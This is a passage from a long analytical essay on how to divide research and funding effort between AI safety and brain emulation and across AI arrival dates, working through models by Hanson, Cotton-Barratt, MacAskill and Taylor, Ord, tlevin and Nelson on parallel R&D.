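With these ratios, Hanson's argument gives a different result for each kind of work. At a probability of 2.5 per cent, emulation is 1/38 as likely as AI. If returns are logarithmic, one person should study emulation for every 38 who study AI scenarios, which means between one and seven people in all, a range that includes five. For protective work, the same rule gives 22 to 28 people, several times the guessed number. With square-root returns, neither kind of work on emulation is neglected.

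The promotional ratio cannot be used in the test, because promotion changes the probabilities. But the ratio does help explain them. If the world spends at least 2,000 times as much on one technology as on another, the first is likely to arrive sooner for that reason alone.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Grantmakers and groups that advise donors often consider neglectedness together with two other factors. *Importance* is how much good it would do to solve a problem, and *tractability* is how readily extra effort makes progress on it. A more exact version defines the three factors so that they multiply:

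good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar).

The last factor is easy to work out. If emulation receives $30 million a year, a grant of $300,000 adds 1 per cent to the field's funding. In a field that receives $1 billion, the same grant adds 0.03 per cent. For a technology that may never arrive, the first factor also has to include the probability of the scenario. A funder that leaves this out will favour improbable catastrophes with large stakes and few people working on them.

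The framework's weakness is its middle factor, tractability, which changes with the size of the field unless returns are logarithmic, though people usually score it as a fixed feature of a problem. For returns of steepness η, the progress from 1 per cent more resources is proportional to a^(1 − η), where a is the field's current resources. With square-root returns, a field with a hundred times the resources gets ten times as much progress from each further 1 per cent. Giving both fields the same tractability score would therefore make the smaller one look 100 times as good at the margin, when it is only 10 times as good. With an η of 2, the smaller field would be 10,000 times as good, so the same scoring would underrate it.

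Rough scoring also makes it easy to count the same fact twice. A crowded field gets a low mark for neglectedness. An assessor who notices that its newest researchers achieve little may also mark it down for tractability, even though they achieve little because the field is crowded. This double counting is hard to notice in ratings on a scale of one to ten, because assessors don't have to define what a point means.

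A more basic objection is that funders pay for individual projects rather than whole problems, and projects within a field may differ more than the averages of two fields do. A funder with a specific proposal can estimate directly what the project would change if its scenario happened. The three factors are most useful before any proposals exist, for deciding where to look for them.

### When a small field is a poor choice

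The summary from the State of Brain Emulation Report concludes that, because the field is small, any person or funder who enters it "can have outsized impact". A newcomer can change the field a great deal, since $10 million would be between a tenth and half of its annual budget, but this doesn't show how much the change would affect the world.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* accepts that emulation is neglected but rates most spending on it as poor value. The memo supposes that if AGI is ten years away, the field will spend $600 million before then, and that all of this work will shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by only two months. Researchers cannot do much in advance about the main remaining bottleneck, the rules by which neurons change, and AI would soon redo most of what they had achieved. Low tractability can offset much of the case for funding a neglected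 field. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, that AI safety receives a hundred times as much effort as emulation, and that emulation research makes a tenth as much progress per doubling of effort. Emulation then has to be a tenth as likely as AI, instead of a hundredth, to deserve the next grant.

The memo also estimates that an extra $10 million would bring emulation about 0.15 months closer after AGI, $100 million 0.3 months and $1 billion half a month. Each tenfold increase in money therefore multiplies the time saved by about 1.7 to 2, which implies an η of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The author thinks the smallest of these budgets might be worth spending and the largest clearly is not. At an η of 0.75 and a hundred-to-one split, emulation would have to be at least 1/32 as likely as AI, so 1/38 falls just short. These are one person's guesses about technical work, though, and a study of emulation's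 consequences might have quite different returns.

Returns can also increase at first. Emulating an insect's brain would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is several years of the whole field's budget even on the highest estimate of current funding. Zanichelli and colleagues think academic labs are poorly suited to such projects and want more specialised start-ups and *focused research organisations*, non-profit groups that build one large tool or dataset and then disband. A donor who adds another small academic grant may therefore achieve little, however neglected the field is. But the project's list also includes cheap items that seem useful by themselves, such as a catalogue of existing datasets or a set of benchmarks for brain models, at around $100,000 each.

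The cost of finding out whether a neglected scenario deserves more attention is closer to one researcher's part-time salary than to the cost of a laboratory. For example, a three-year budget for Hanson's research on Open Philanthropy's website, starting in May 2016, comes to about $80,000 a year. It covers a quarter of his time during the academic year, half of his summers, assistants' wages and some travel.

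Sometimes people avoid a field for a good reason. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* compares emulation with AI safety research that engaged with early forms of AGI. The essay argues that this safety research sped up AI without showing how to build an aligned AGI, and that emulation research would repeat the pattern through its partial results. If this is right, the shortage of emulation researchers is a good thing, at least for work that advances the technology. The 2026 memo puts the effect lower, estimating that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Neither work gives a reason to avoid studying what emulation would do.

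A field may also be neglected for reasons unrelated to its merit. Hanson thinks academics choose topics that let them show how clever they are, so useful topics that are bad for showing off get little attention. In his 2016 post he added that thinkers like to join a large group whose members confirm one another's judgement. If so, the number of people in a field is a poor guide to its promise, and a funder has to find out whether anyone examined the field and rejected it. Participants in the 2011 workshop did examine emulation and advised against speeding it up, and the memo's author says practically everyone who has thought about the question expects AGI to come first. These people are a small group, and many of them know one another's arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

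Old judgements can also go out of date. The ancient historian who writes *Book and Sword* doubts that he could add anything to a question that clever people have argued about for 200 years, unless new sources or methods have appeared. Brain mapping does have new methods. Since the first worm connectome, reconstructing a neuron has become far cheaper and researchers can record far more neurons at once, so a 2011 judgement about what emulation research could achieve needs checking. But AI has also advanced, which weakens the case for emulation on timing.

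Finally, a field that is small today may have grown by the time a grant produces results. In The Transmitter's *How will the field’s relationship to industry change over the next decade?* (2025), most of the neuroscientists surveyed predicted that the neurotechnology industry would grow and work more closely with academic researchers. If companies will soon fund better brain recording because patients will buy the devices, a philanthropist who funds it now mainly makes it available sooner. Public funding, however, can shrink. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports deep anxiety among researchers about cuts in the United States, which could leave basic work more neglected than past budgets suggest.

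Such a ratio can change quickly. The technical workforce in AI safety has grown by about 21 per cent a year, which doubles it in under four years. A funder choosing today between a doctoral student in AI safety and one in the ethics of emulation should consider how large each field will be when the student joins it in 2030. If AI safety keeps growing at this rate and emulation stays the same size, the protective ratio will have risen from about 200 to about 400, and the case for funding the emulation student will be stronger than it looks from the present count.

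### Does AI take too much of the thinking about the future?

Groups that set priorities for others have shifted heavily towards AI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their emulation roadmap, closed in 2024. The Foresight Institute still supports work on emulation, but its recent workshops and grants present it as a contribution to safe AI. Even Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment, along with basic science and medicine, among the reasons people give for pursuing emulation.

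Hanson objected to this concentration in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. His main complaint concerned the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who think about the future in their spare time. He believed that far too many of them had settled on AI risk, about which they could do little, and he wanted to see a book with one chapter on AI and nineteen on other scenarios. He was less worried about professional researchers. He said a dozen people might be enough to keep asking whether the time had come to work on AI risk, and a hundred might be justified if they also advanced subjects such as decision theory. The present 1,100 is well above either number.

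*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* questions what the other nineteen topics would be. It argues that either technological progress stops for good or AGI eventually becomes central to everything people do. The second outcome includes a world that reaches emulation first, because the emulations would go on to invent AGI. A discussion below the reply identifies the book Hanson had in mind as *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which has about twenty chapters on particular dangers, including one on AI. That partly explains the disagreement, because there are many particular dangers, such as pandemics, asteroids and wars, but far fewer technologies that could transform the world by themselves.

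The reply is right that AI may matter enormously even if it arrives second. But today's work on AI might matter less in that case, because emulated researchers might redo most of it. Suppose 30 per cent of its value would survive. For someone who accepts Hanson's one in three chance of emulation first, the probability to use for AI then rises from 67 to 77 per cent. Emulation's 33 per cent is still over two fifths of that, so emulation would deserve a large share of attention. For someone who puts the chance of emulation first at 0.5 per cent, the correction is negligible. The point about AI arriving second doesn't decide how much attention emulation should get in either case.

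Hanson later moved closer to his critics on probability. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that the most likely cause of the next great jump in economic growth is an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as emulations but perhaps in "more alien forms". He still disagrees with them, but more about danger. He expects the transition to last roughly a decade and thinks ordinary testing of large computer systems would have plenty of time to reveal alignment problems. Someone who agrees with him could accept that AI is the most probable path and still want fewer people working on its risks now.

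In the 2019 interview, he also questioned whether AI has unusually high stakes. Human values have changed greatly over history, he argued, and would probably keep changing without AI, so a future run by our biological descendants might not preserve what we care about either. If the stakes are equal, only probability, tractability and existing effort are left to compare in the test. His critics' main answer is that people have time to object when values drift over centuries, but might not if a powerful AI had the wrong aims.

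Hanson proposed dividing effort according to probability. Because he forecast a century or more before human-level AI, his rule would give a large share of attention to whatever might happen in the meantime. With the Metaculus figures, the same rule would give AI about 97 per cent of the attention divided between AI and emulation. The complaint that AI crowds out emulation in particular was therefore reasonable on his forecasts but is hard to defend on current ones.

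The part about amateurs holds up better. An amateur essay on AI risk joins thousands of others and is unlikely to make a point that specialists missed. One on how courts should treat a copied person, or on what happens to wages if embryo selection works, might be among the first serious treatments of its subject. Published surveys of the future are less focused on AI than the conversation he described. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, devotes about a quarter of one of its eight chapters to AI.

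Professional study of the neglected scenarios would cost little. Ten projects on the scale of Hanson's would need about $800,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit to AI safety and security. Qualified people to check the work might be harder to find than the money, because perhaps five people in the world study emulation full time.

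## Dividing effort between early and late arrival of AI

Someone who accepts the Metaculus figures and gives nearly all their attention to AI still has to decide which AI to prepare for. If it arrives in 2028, one of today's leading companies will probably build it, using methods much like current ones, and only people already in the field will have time to help. If it arrives in 2045, the leading developer may be a government or a company that does not exist yet, and a funder has time to train people, found organisations and change laws. Writers call a forecast of the arrival date a *timeline*, so someone with short timelines expects AI soon.

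A funder can choose between arrival dates the same way as between technologies, by multiplying the probability of each scenario by its leverage, or how much good a unit of effort would do in it. Researchers have tried several times to estimate leverage for different dates.

### Work that can wait

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that most research on specific risks should wait, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what would help. He called this nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later discover that another risk was greater, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done straight away would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

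Other kinds of work are worth more if they start early. Researchers should find out soon if their field is heading in the wrong direction, and people who train early have more years in which to use their skills. Recruitment compounds, because recruits bring in others. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore wanted strategy, training and recruitment to come first, with more of the specialist research in later decades. Research in which each stage builds on the last might need an earlier start, but he was unsure how much earlier.

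This advice assumed that there was plenty of time. In the expert survey that Ord used, the median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers who took part, which left roughly 25 to 35 years. If AI arrives while the recruits are still training, recruiting and training them will achieve very little. Ord later added a note crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt with a reason to do some direct research early. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work will matter more.

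This effect can be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early and an 80 per cent chance of arriving late, and that work on either scenario has logarithmic returns. The community has 100 units of effort to spend now, and people who join later will add 900 if AI has not arrived by then. With logarithmic returns, the best split is proportional to the probabilities, so early arrival should get 200 of the 1,000 units. Only 100 are available in time, so the community should spend all of them on early arrival, even though late arrival is four times as likely.

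### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this argument into a model. He defined "soon" as human-level AI arriving within twenty years, by 2035, and "later" as it arriving in the fifty years after that. He left out dates beyond that because present work would probably matter less for them.

An extra unit of work on either problem is worth the chance of facing that problem, p, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it. The next unit then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is everything that anyone will have spent by the time the solution is needed. He also includes a factor n for how relevant present work will turn out to be, which is Ord's nearsightedness.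 With S for soon and L for later, the value of extra work on the early problem relative to the late one is

[p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)].

The last ratio is the other way up because a unit of work matters less when it joins a larger total.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates. The table includes a fourth ratio, which his second model uses.

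| Ratio | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total resources by the time of need, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done up to 2015, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI would do about three times as much good as one on late AI, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

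This first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so his second model goes to the opposite extreme. It assumes that work attracts more work, and that the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. A donor who raises the total so far by 1 per cent then keeps it 1 per cent higher for good. Under logarithmic returns, an extra 1 per cent is worth the same whatever the total has become, so the date of arrival no longer matters. What matters is how large one unit is compared with the work already done, h, and the relative value becomes

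[p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [h(L) ÷ h(S)] = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On this model, work on late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the true value to fall between the two results. He concluded that neither kind of work was better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that work on late AI was useful mainly for attracting more people. He also took the models as weak evidence that the field should pay more attention to early AI.

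### How firm the numbers are

Only five people estimated three of the four ratios, and they disagreed widely. In the first model, early work is worth 0.12 times as much as late work if every estimate takes its lowest value, and 153 times as much if every estimate takes its highest. Probably nobody held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt says switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. The eight people who estimated the probabilities also did so after a group discussion, so their opinions are not independent.

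Medians can also mislead because the value of extra work depends on the average of 1/r, where r is the total resources devoted to the problem, and futures in which few people work on it contribute most to that average. If the total is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 units, the expected value of the next unit is the same as if the total were known to be about 20, far below the mean of 505. So a funder who thinks there is a fair chance that interest in late AI will collapse should value work on it more highly than they would if they relied on the median forecast.

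Cotton-Barratt also warns that his results depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption. Applying other values of η to his median estimates gives very different results.

| Steepness | Value of early relative to late work, if present work does not attract more | The same, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| η = 1 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| η = 2 | 33 | 6.6 |

If work attracts more work, the value of early work falls to a fifth, however steeply returns diminish. With square-root returns, the first model then gives no reason to favour early AI.

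Better estimates might therefore be worth paying for. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, offers a way to measure their value to a funder who is unsure which of two forecasts of AI's arrival date to trust. Cook compares the best spending plan under the funder's current weights on the two forecasts with the best plan under the weights the funder would choose after more thought, and judges both plans by the revised weights. If the two plans do almost equally well, there is little point in paying for more research on the date.

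The probabilities have changed most since 2015. A ratio of 0.22 means an 18 per cent chance that AI arrives by 2035, if it arrives by 2085. Metaculus forecasters now give general AI a 75 per cent chance of arriving by October 2036, so what Cotton-Barratt called "soon" is now more likely than not. A funder cannot simply put the new probability into Cotton-Barratt's formula, because the other ratios have changed too. Far more people now work on AI safety than in 2015, and much of the current disagreement is about dates within the twenty years he called "soon".

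### What else has to go well

MacAskill returned to the subject with Mia Taylor in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill and Taylor consider three scenarios, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate the leverage in each scenario but not its probability.

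Their main addition is to separate two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* comes from making it less likely that AI systems seize control from people, and equals the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a group from using AI to stage a coup, and equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose the risk of takeover were 40 per cent with early AI and 20 per cent with late AI. The same improvement would then be worth a third more if AI came late, because the chance of avoiding a takeover would be 80 per cent rather than 60 per cent.

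MacAskill and Taylor think the earliest scenario probably offers the most leverage to people who are trying to prevent a takeover and can start work at once. There would be too little time to train newcomers, so experienced researchers and policymakers would be scarce. They estimate that the future would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, so someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 should favour 2027 only if they could cut it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points then.

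Funders have reason to focus on a later arrival date, closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027, and money, staff and knowledge can grow in the meantime. MacAskill and Taylor cite past growth of 10 to 25 per cent a year in the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff. Over the eight extra years, growth at those rates would multiply resources by between two and six. If AI improves more slowly once it can do its own research, there may also be a period in which funders can pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while people still control them. But by 2035 governments and other donors will have had longer to notice the danger, so any one funder will have less to add.

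For people who want to improve the long-run trajectory, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest focusing on the 2045 scenario. They expect takeover to be less likely by then, because safety research will have advanced and slower progress would give developers time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. However, today's systems gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not. MacAskill and Taylor are also unsure whether the future would be easier to improve if AI came late. People would understand the problems better, but today's safety researchers have close links with the leading AI companies and might have much less influence over a government project or developers in China.

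None of the three answers accounts for how likely each scenario is. If the 2027 scenario had a 10 per cent chance and the 2035 scenario 30 per cent, a direct worker would have to reduce the risk about 4 to 4.7 times as much in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on it, instead of 1.3 to 1.5 times. So someone could accept all of MacAskill and Taylor's reasoning about leverage and still choose to focus on a later date.

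### How the appendix gets its figures

The 30 to 50 per cent range comes from an appendix in which Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities for each date. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the earlier items in the list have gone well. The table shows percentages for 2027, 2035 and 2045, in that order, and the last row is the product of the four probabilities for each date.

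| Chance of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76 / 80 / 75 | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1 |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97 / 96 / 95 | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5 |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57 / 65 / 55 | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7 |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection and of bargaining between values | 50 / 55 / 40 | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1 |
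| All four | 21 / 27 / 16 | 4.4 / 6.8 / 4.2 |

The appendix gives Taylor's 2045 total as 14 per cent, but her four figures multiply to 16 per cent. Her estimates therefore imply that the future is about 75 per cent better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, not 93 per cent better as the appendix reports. The comparison between 2027 and 2035 hardly changes.

Taylor shows much of her calculation only for the first row. She starts with the chance that the United States or China gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. For 2027 she puts this chance at 85 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China. She then estimates the risk that a small group seizes power in the leading country, at 22 per cent if that is the United States and about 50 per cent if it is China. Together these give a 24 per cent risk of such a seizure. She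 thinks that by 2045 China would be more likely than the United States to gain such a lead, and that this cancels out the benefit of a better-prepared world.

On the first two rows alone, the future would be only 4 to 6 per cent better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Nearly all the advantage comes from the rows on values and reflection, and Taylor calls her figures for those "illegible guesses". MacAskill and Taylor name extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less if AI comes early, but the first row accounts for less than a fifth of the difference. Some of the rest may reflect the same worry, since a ruling group of a hundred people would pass the first test but might still fail the third.

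MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in these numbers. They initially expected the future to go better the later AI arrived, but changed their minds after making the estimates. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They consider the numbers less important than the conceptual point that reducing takeover risk is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well.

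The two also disagree by a factor of between four and five about how good the future would be. This hardly affects the choice of date, which depends only on ratios, but it matters a great deal for the choice between work on preventing takeover and work on trajectory. A footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, defines 0 as the value of a future in which AI takes over and 1 as the value of the best achievable future. If AI arrives in 2035 with a 20 per cent risk of takeover, raising the value of a takeover-free future by 0.01 does about as much good as cutting the risk by 3 percentage points on Taylor's figures, or by nearly 12 points on MacAskill's.

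### Hedging on early AI and betting on it

Ord had meanwhile come to doubt that anyone should plan around a single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that most of them have wide ranges themselves. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, gave it only a 28 per cent chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, with 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for later.

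Ord distinguishes hedging on early AI from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as if AI will come early and neglecting the chance that it comes late. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He thinks the people already working on AI risk hedge strongly and may have started to bet, though he admits it is hard to know what they are all doing.

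The hedging Ord describes may not reduce expected value. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, even someone who only wants to maximize expected value should put extra effort into early work, because so few people will have time to do it. A funder is hedging in the stricter sense only when they put more effort into early work than would maximize expected value.

Ord argues for preparing for late AI partly because the world will be so different by then. By 2035, a financial crash may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment caused by AI may have transformed public opinion. Plans tailored to today's politicians and companies would then be much less useful. Plans that look hopeless now might succeed. Ord told Wiblin, for example, that mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters. He also worries that if many years pass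 without transformative AI, the public will dismiss the people who warned about it, so he advises them to avoid claims that would look foolish in 2035.

The other part of Ord's case concerns projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. His example is a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time once they have allowed for AI.

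Work that is unfinished when AI arrives may also keep some of its value. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI systems could take up an incomplete line of research, and that people who already understood the research fairly well could direct those systems better. On this view, a funder should support some research that people alone could not finish for decades. The argument is strongest for conceptual research and hardly applies to a book meant to persuade a government before AI arrives.

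One reader of Ord's essay accepted his wide range of dates but still thought most people should concentrate on early AI. The reader argued that early AI would be more dangerous, so good work could make more difference, and that preparations for early AI usually remain useful if AI comes late, while preparations for late AI are less often useful if it comes early. Someone else doubted that preparing for early AI is harmless, because AI companies seem to justify building powerful systems by saying that AI is coming soon anyway and that careful developers should be in the lead.

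Another objection was that the community does not hedge well even against early AI. Few of its research programmes on problems other than AI alignment include any plan for solving those problems if AI comes within a few years. If this is right, counting the people who expect AI soon would overstate how well prepared they are for it.

Some of the disagreement may be about which event people are forecasting. Ord's definition of transformative AI covers systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong aims, or that have doubled the speed of technological progress. The two kinds of system could arrive years apart. He uses a loose definition because he wants to know when preparations have to be finished, and no precisely measurable milestone marks that moment.

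### Where effort changes the outcome most

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons to focus on early arrival and reasons to focus on late arrival. Two of them show that the choice depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. People who think the overall danger is low may think most of it comes from early arrival. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early, with a 30 per cent risk of disaster if it does, and an 80 per cent chance of arriving late, with a 5 per cent risk. Early arrival then accounts for 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival for 4.

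People who think disaster is very likely may reach the opposite conclusion, because they see little hope of changing the outcome if AI comes early. One way to model this is to assume that a given amount of work doubles the odds of success, whatever they are.

| Chance of success without the work | Chance with the work | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 46% | 16 |
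| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

The work achieves most where success and failure are both quite likely. Someone who puts the chance of success at 5 per cent if AI comes early and 30 per cent if it comes late gains more than three times as much from working on late AI. Someone who puts the chances at 50 and 95 per cent gains seven times as much from working on early AI. Two people could therefore agree on when AI is likely to arrive and that early AI is more dangerous, but one could choose to work on early AI and the other on late AI.

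Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early AI somewhat stronger and suggests aiming at roughly the thirtieth percentile, the date by which there is a 30 per cent chance that AI has arrived. That date depends on the forecast, and is around 2033 on Ord's estimates and around 2029 on Kokotajlo's.

### Weighting dates by leverage

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) forecasts when important decisions about AI will happen, which may be well before or after any technical milestone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, supplied rough weights for the timing of those decisions. The post multiplies each period's weight by how much a person's work could affect decisions in that period, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

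| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Leverage may be greater before 2029 because few people are working on the problem yet and researchers can probably tell which companies, countries and methods will matter. The leverage figures are weak, however. They come from median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and tlevin says they could be totally wrong. With multipliers of 2 and 1/2 instead of 3 and 1/3, the shares would be 32, 26, 21 and 21 per cent, much closer to an even split.

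The post applies the method to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. If they plan around a single date, the end of 2033, the options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the usual effectiveness equals seven ordinary years. With the unweighted shares, the degree wins, about 63 to 60. With weighting by leverage, it loses, about 61 to 87, because the student is not working when leverage is highest. The degree would lose if leverage before 2029 were at least 1.2 times its later level, so the result does not depend on a multiplier as high as 3.

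The same reasoning weakens but does not defeat Ord's case for long projects. Suppose early arrival would come before a five-year project could have any effect, and work has three times as much leverage if AI arrives early. With a one in five chance of early arrival, the project has to be about 1.75 times as good as quicker work to be worth choosing. With an even chance, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for full automation of AI research by March 2031, it has to be four times as good. Some projects would meet either threshold, and Ord accepts that the extra value of direct work now sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

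The weighted shares are hard to use as targets for a whole community because they already include a judgement about neglectedness. That judgement helps one person decide what to work on next, but it goes out of date as others follow. A community would also need to know how its effort is divided now, and Delaney says only that such a count might be interesting to do. Ord suspects that early AI gets too much emphasis, while tlevin suspects that the present division is about right.

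### From dates to technologies

Cotton-Barratt's first model applies to any two risks, so it also fits a choice between AI and emulation. Under this model, the earlier comparison of headcounts should instead compare the total resources each problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution. Emulation may receive much more work later, especially if AI arrives first and can do some of it. If protective work on AI gets about 200 times as much effort as protective work on emulation, and the probabilities are 95 per cent for AI and 4.5 per cent for emulation, then with logarithmic returns and equal stakes the next unit of effort would do about 9.5 times as much good on emulation. If later work multiplied emulation's total by ten and only doubled AI's, the advantage would fall to 1.9. The calculation uses 4.5 per cent, which gives full weight to emulation arriving after AI, because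 the lower figure of 2.5 per cent already allows for work that AI could redo.

MacAskill and Taylor's distinction matters even more for emulation, because a world that reaches emulation first probably still has to survive the arrival of AI. If the AI transition has a 50% chance of going well, protective work that makes the emulation transition 10 percentage points safer adds only 5 points to the chance of a good future. A funder should discount protective work on any path for the dangers that would remain even if the work succeeded.

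Researchers can shift effort between dates more easily than between technologies. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, that will be obvious, and most people who prepared for early AI can use the same skills to prepare for a later arrival. Delaney considers this a reason to start with early AI, except for work that can't be rushed at the end, such as building a community. A specialist in AI alignment could not switch to emulation security as easily, and by the time emulation looked close, there might be no experienced researchers to learn from. This favours keeping a few people working on a neglected technology even while most of the field concentrates on the near future.

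The weight given to emulation also depends on the weight given to late arrival, because nearly all of emulation's chance of coming first is in futures where AI arrives late. Suppose emulation has a 5 per cent chance of coming first if the important decisions fall after 2036, and none otherwise. It then accounts for 2 per cent of what matters under Greenblatt's weights, but only about 0.65 per cent after tlevin's adjustment for leverage. Part of that adjustment reflects an expectation that many more people will work on AI risk in later years, and there is less reason to expect the same for emulation. If work on emulation had three times the leverage that tlevin gives to other work on the period after 2036, its share would return to about 2 per cent.

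## Lessons from parallel research programmes

Governments and companies often want a particular result without knowing which of several methods will produce it. In the 1950s, economists at RAND, which advised the US Air Force, studied how to manage such projects and objected to planners specifying a whole weapon before anyone knew what would work. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended running several projects side by side in the early stages, while each is still cheap. Nelson thought this made most sense when the advance sought was large, the best design was unclear, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

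### Nelson's model

In Richard Nelson's 1961 version of the model, an air force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of proving good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. The air force can test several designs at once, then finish a good one, or a poor one if none is good. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) works through the model and gets these averages.

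| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | 78% | $91 million | 46 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96 million | 44 months |

The second prototype more than pays for itself, because it makes the air force less likely to be stuck with a poor design. Any further prototypes save time. If saving a month is worth $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three.

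Scherer notes that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. Suppose the air force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is poor too. The expected cost falls to about $80 million, but the expected time rises to 66 months. Compared with this plan, building two at once is worth the extra money only if each month saved is worth more than about half a million dollars. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify parallel work, because a patient funder can try one approach at a time.

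A mixture of parallel and sequential experiments is often better than either extreme. Scherer considers experiments that cost $1,000 each and have a 1 per cent chance of success. A success would be worth $25,000 a year for over two decades. A funder that has to run all the experiments in one year should run 108. If it can spread them over two years and stop after a success, it should plan for 87 a year. The two-year plan raises the overall chance of success from 66 to 83 per cent and is substantially more profitable. A third or fourth year adds little more.

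### When approaches fail together

Suppose three approaches each have a 30 per cent chance of working, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 66 per cent.

Now suppose all three rest on the same assumption, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each has a 60 per cent chance of working if the assumption holds. Each approach still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 47 per cent. The third approach adds only 5 percentage points, compared with 15 if the approaches were independent, and adding more approaches could never raise the chance of at least one success above 50 per cent.

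A funder gains more from approaches that would fail for different reasons than from a larger number of similar ones. Scherer warns that an organisation running several trials may favour the same broad technical approach in all of them, which lowers the value of each extra trial.

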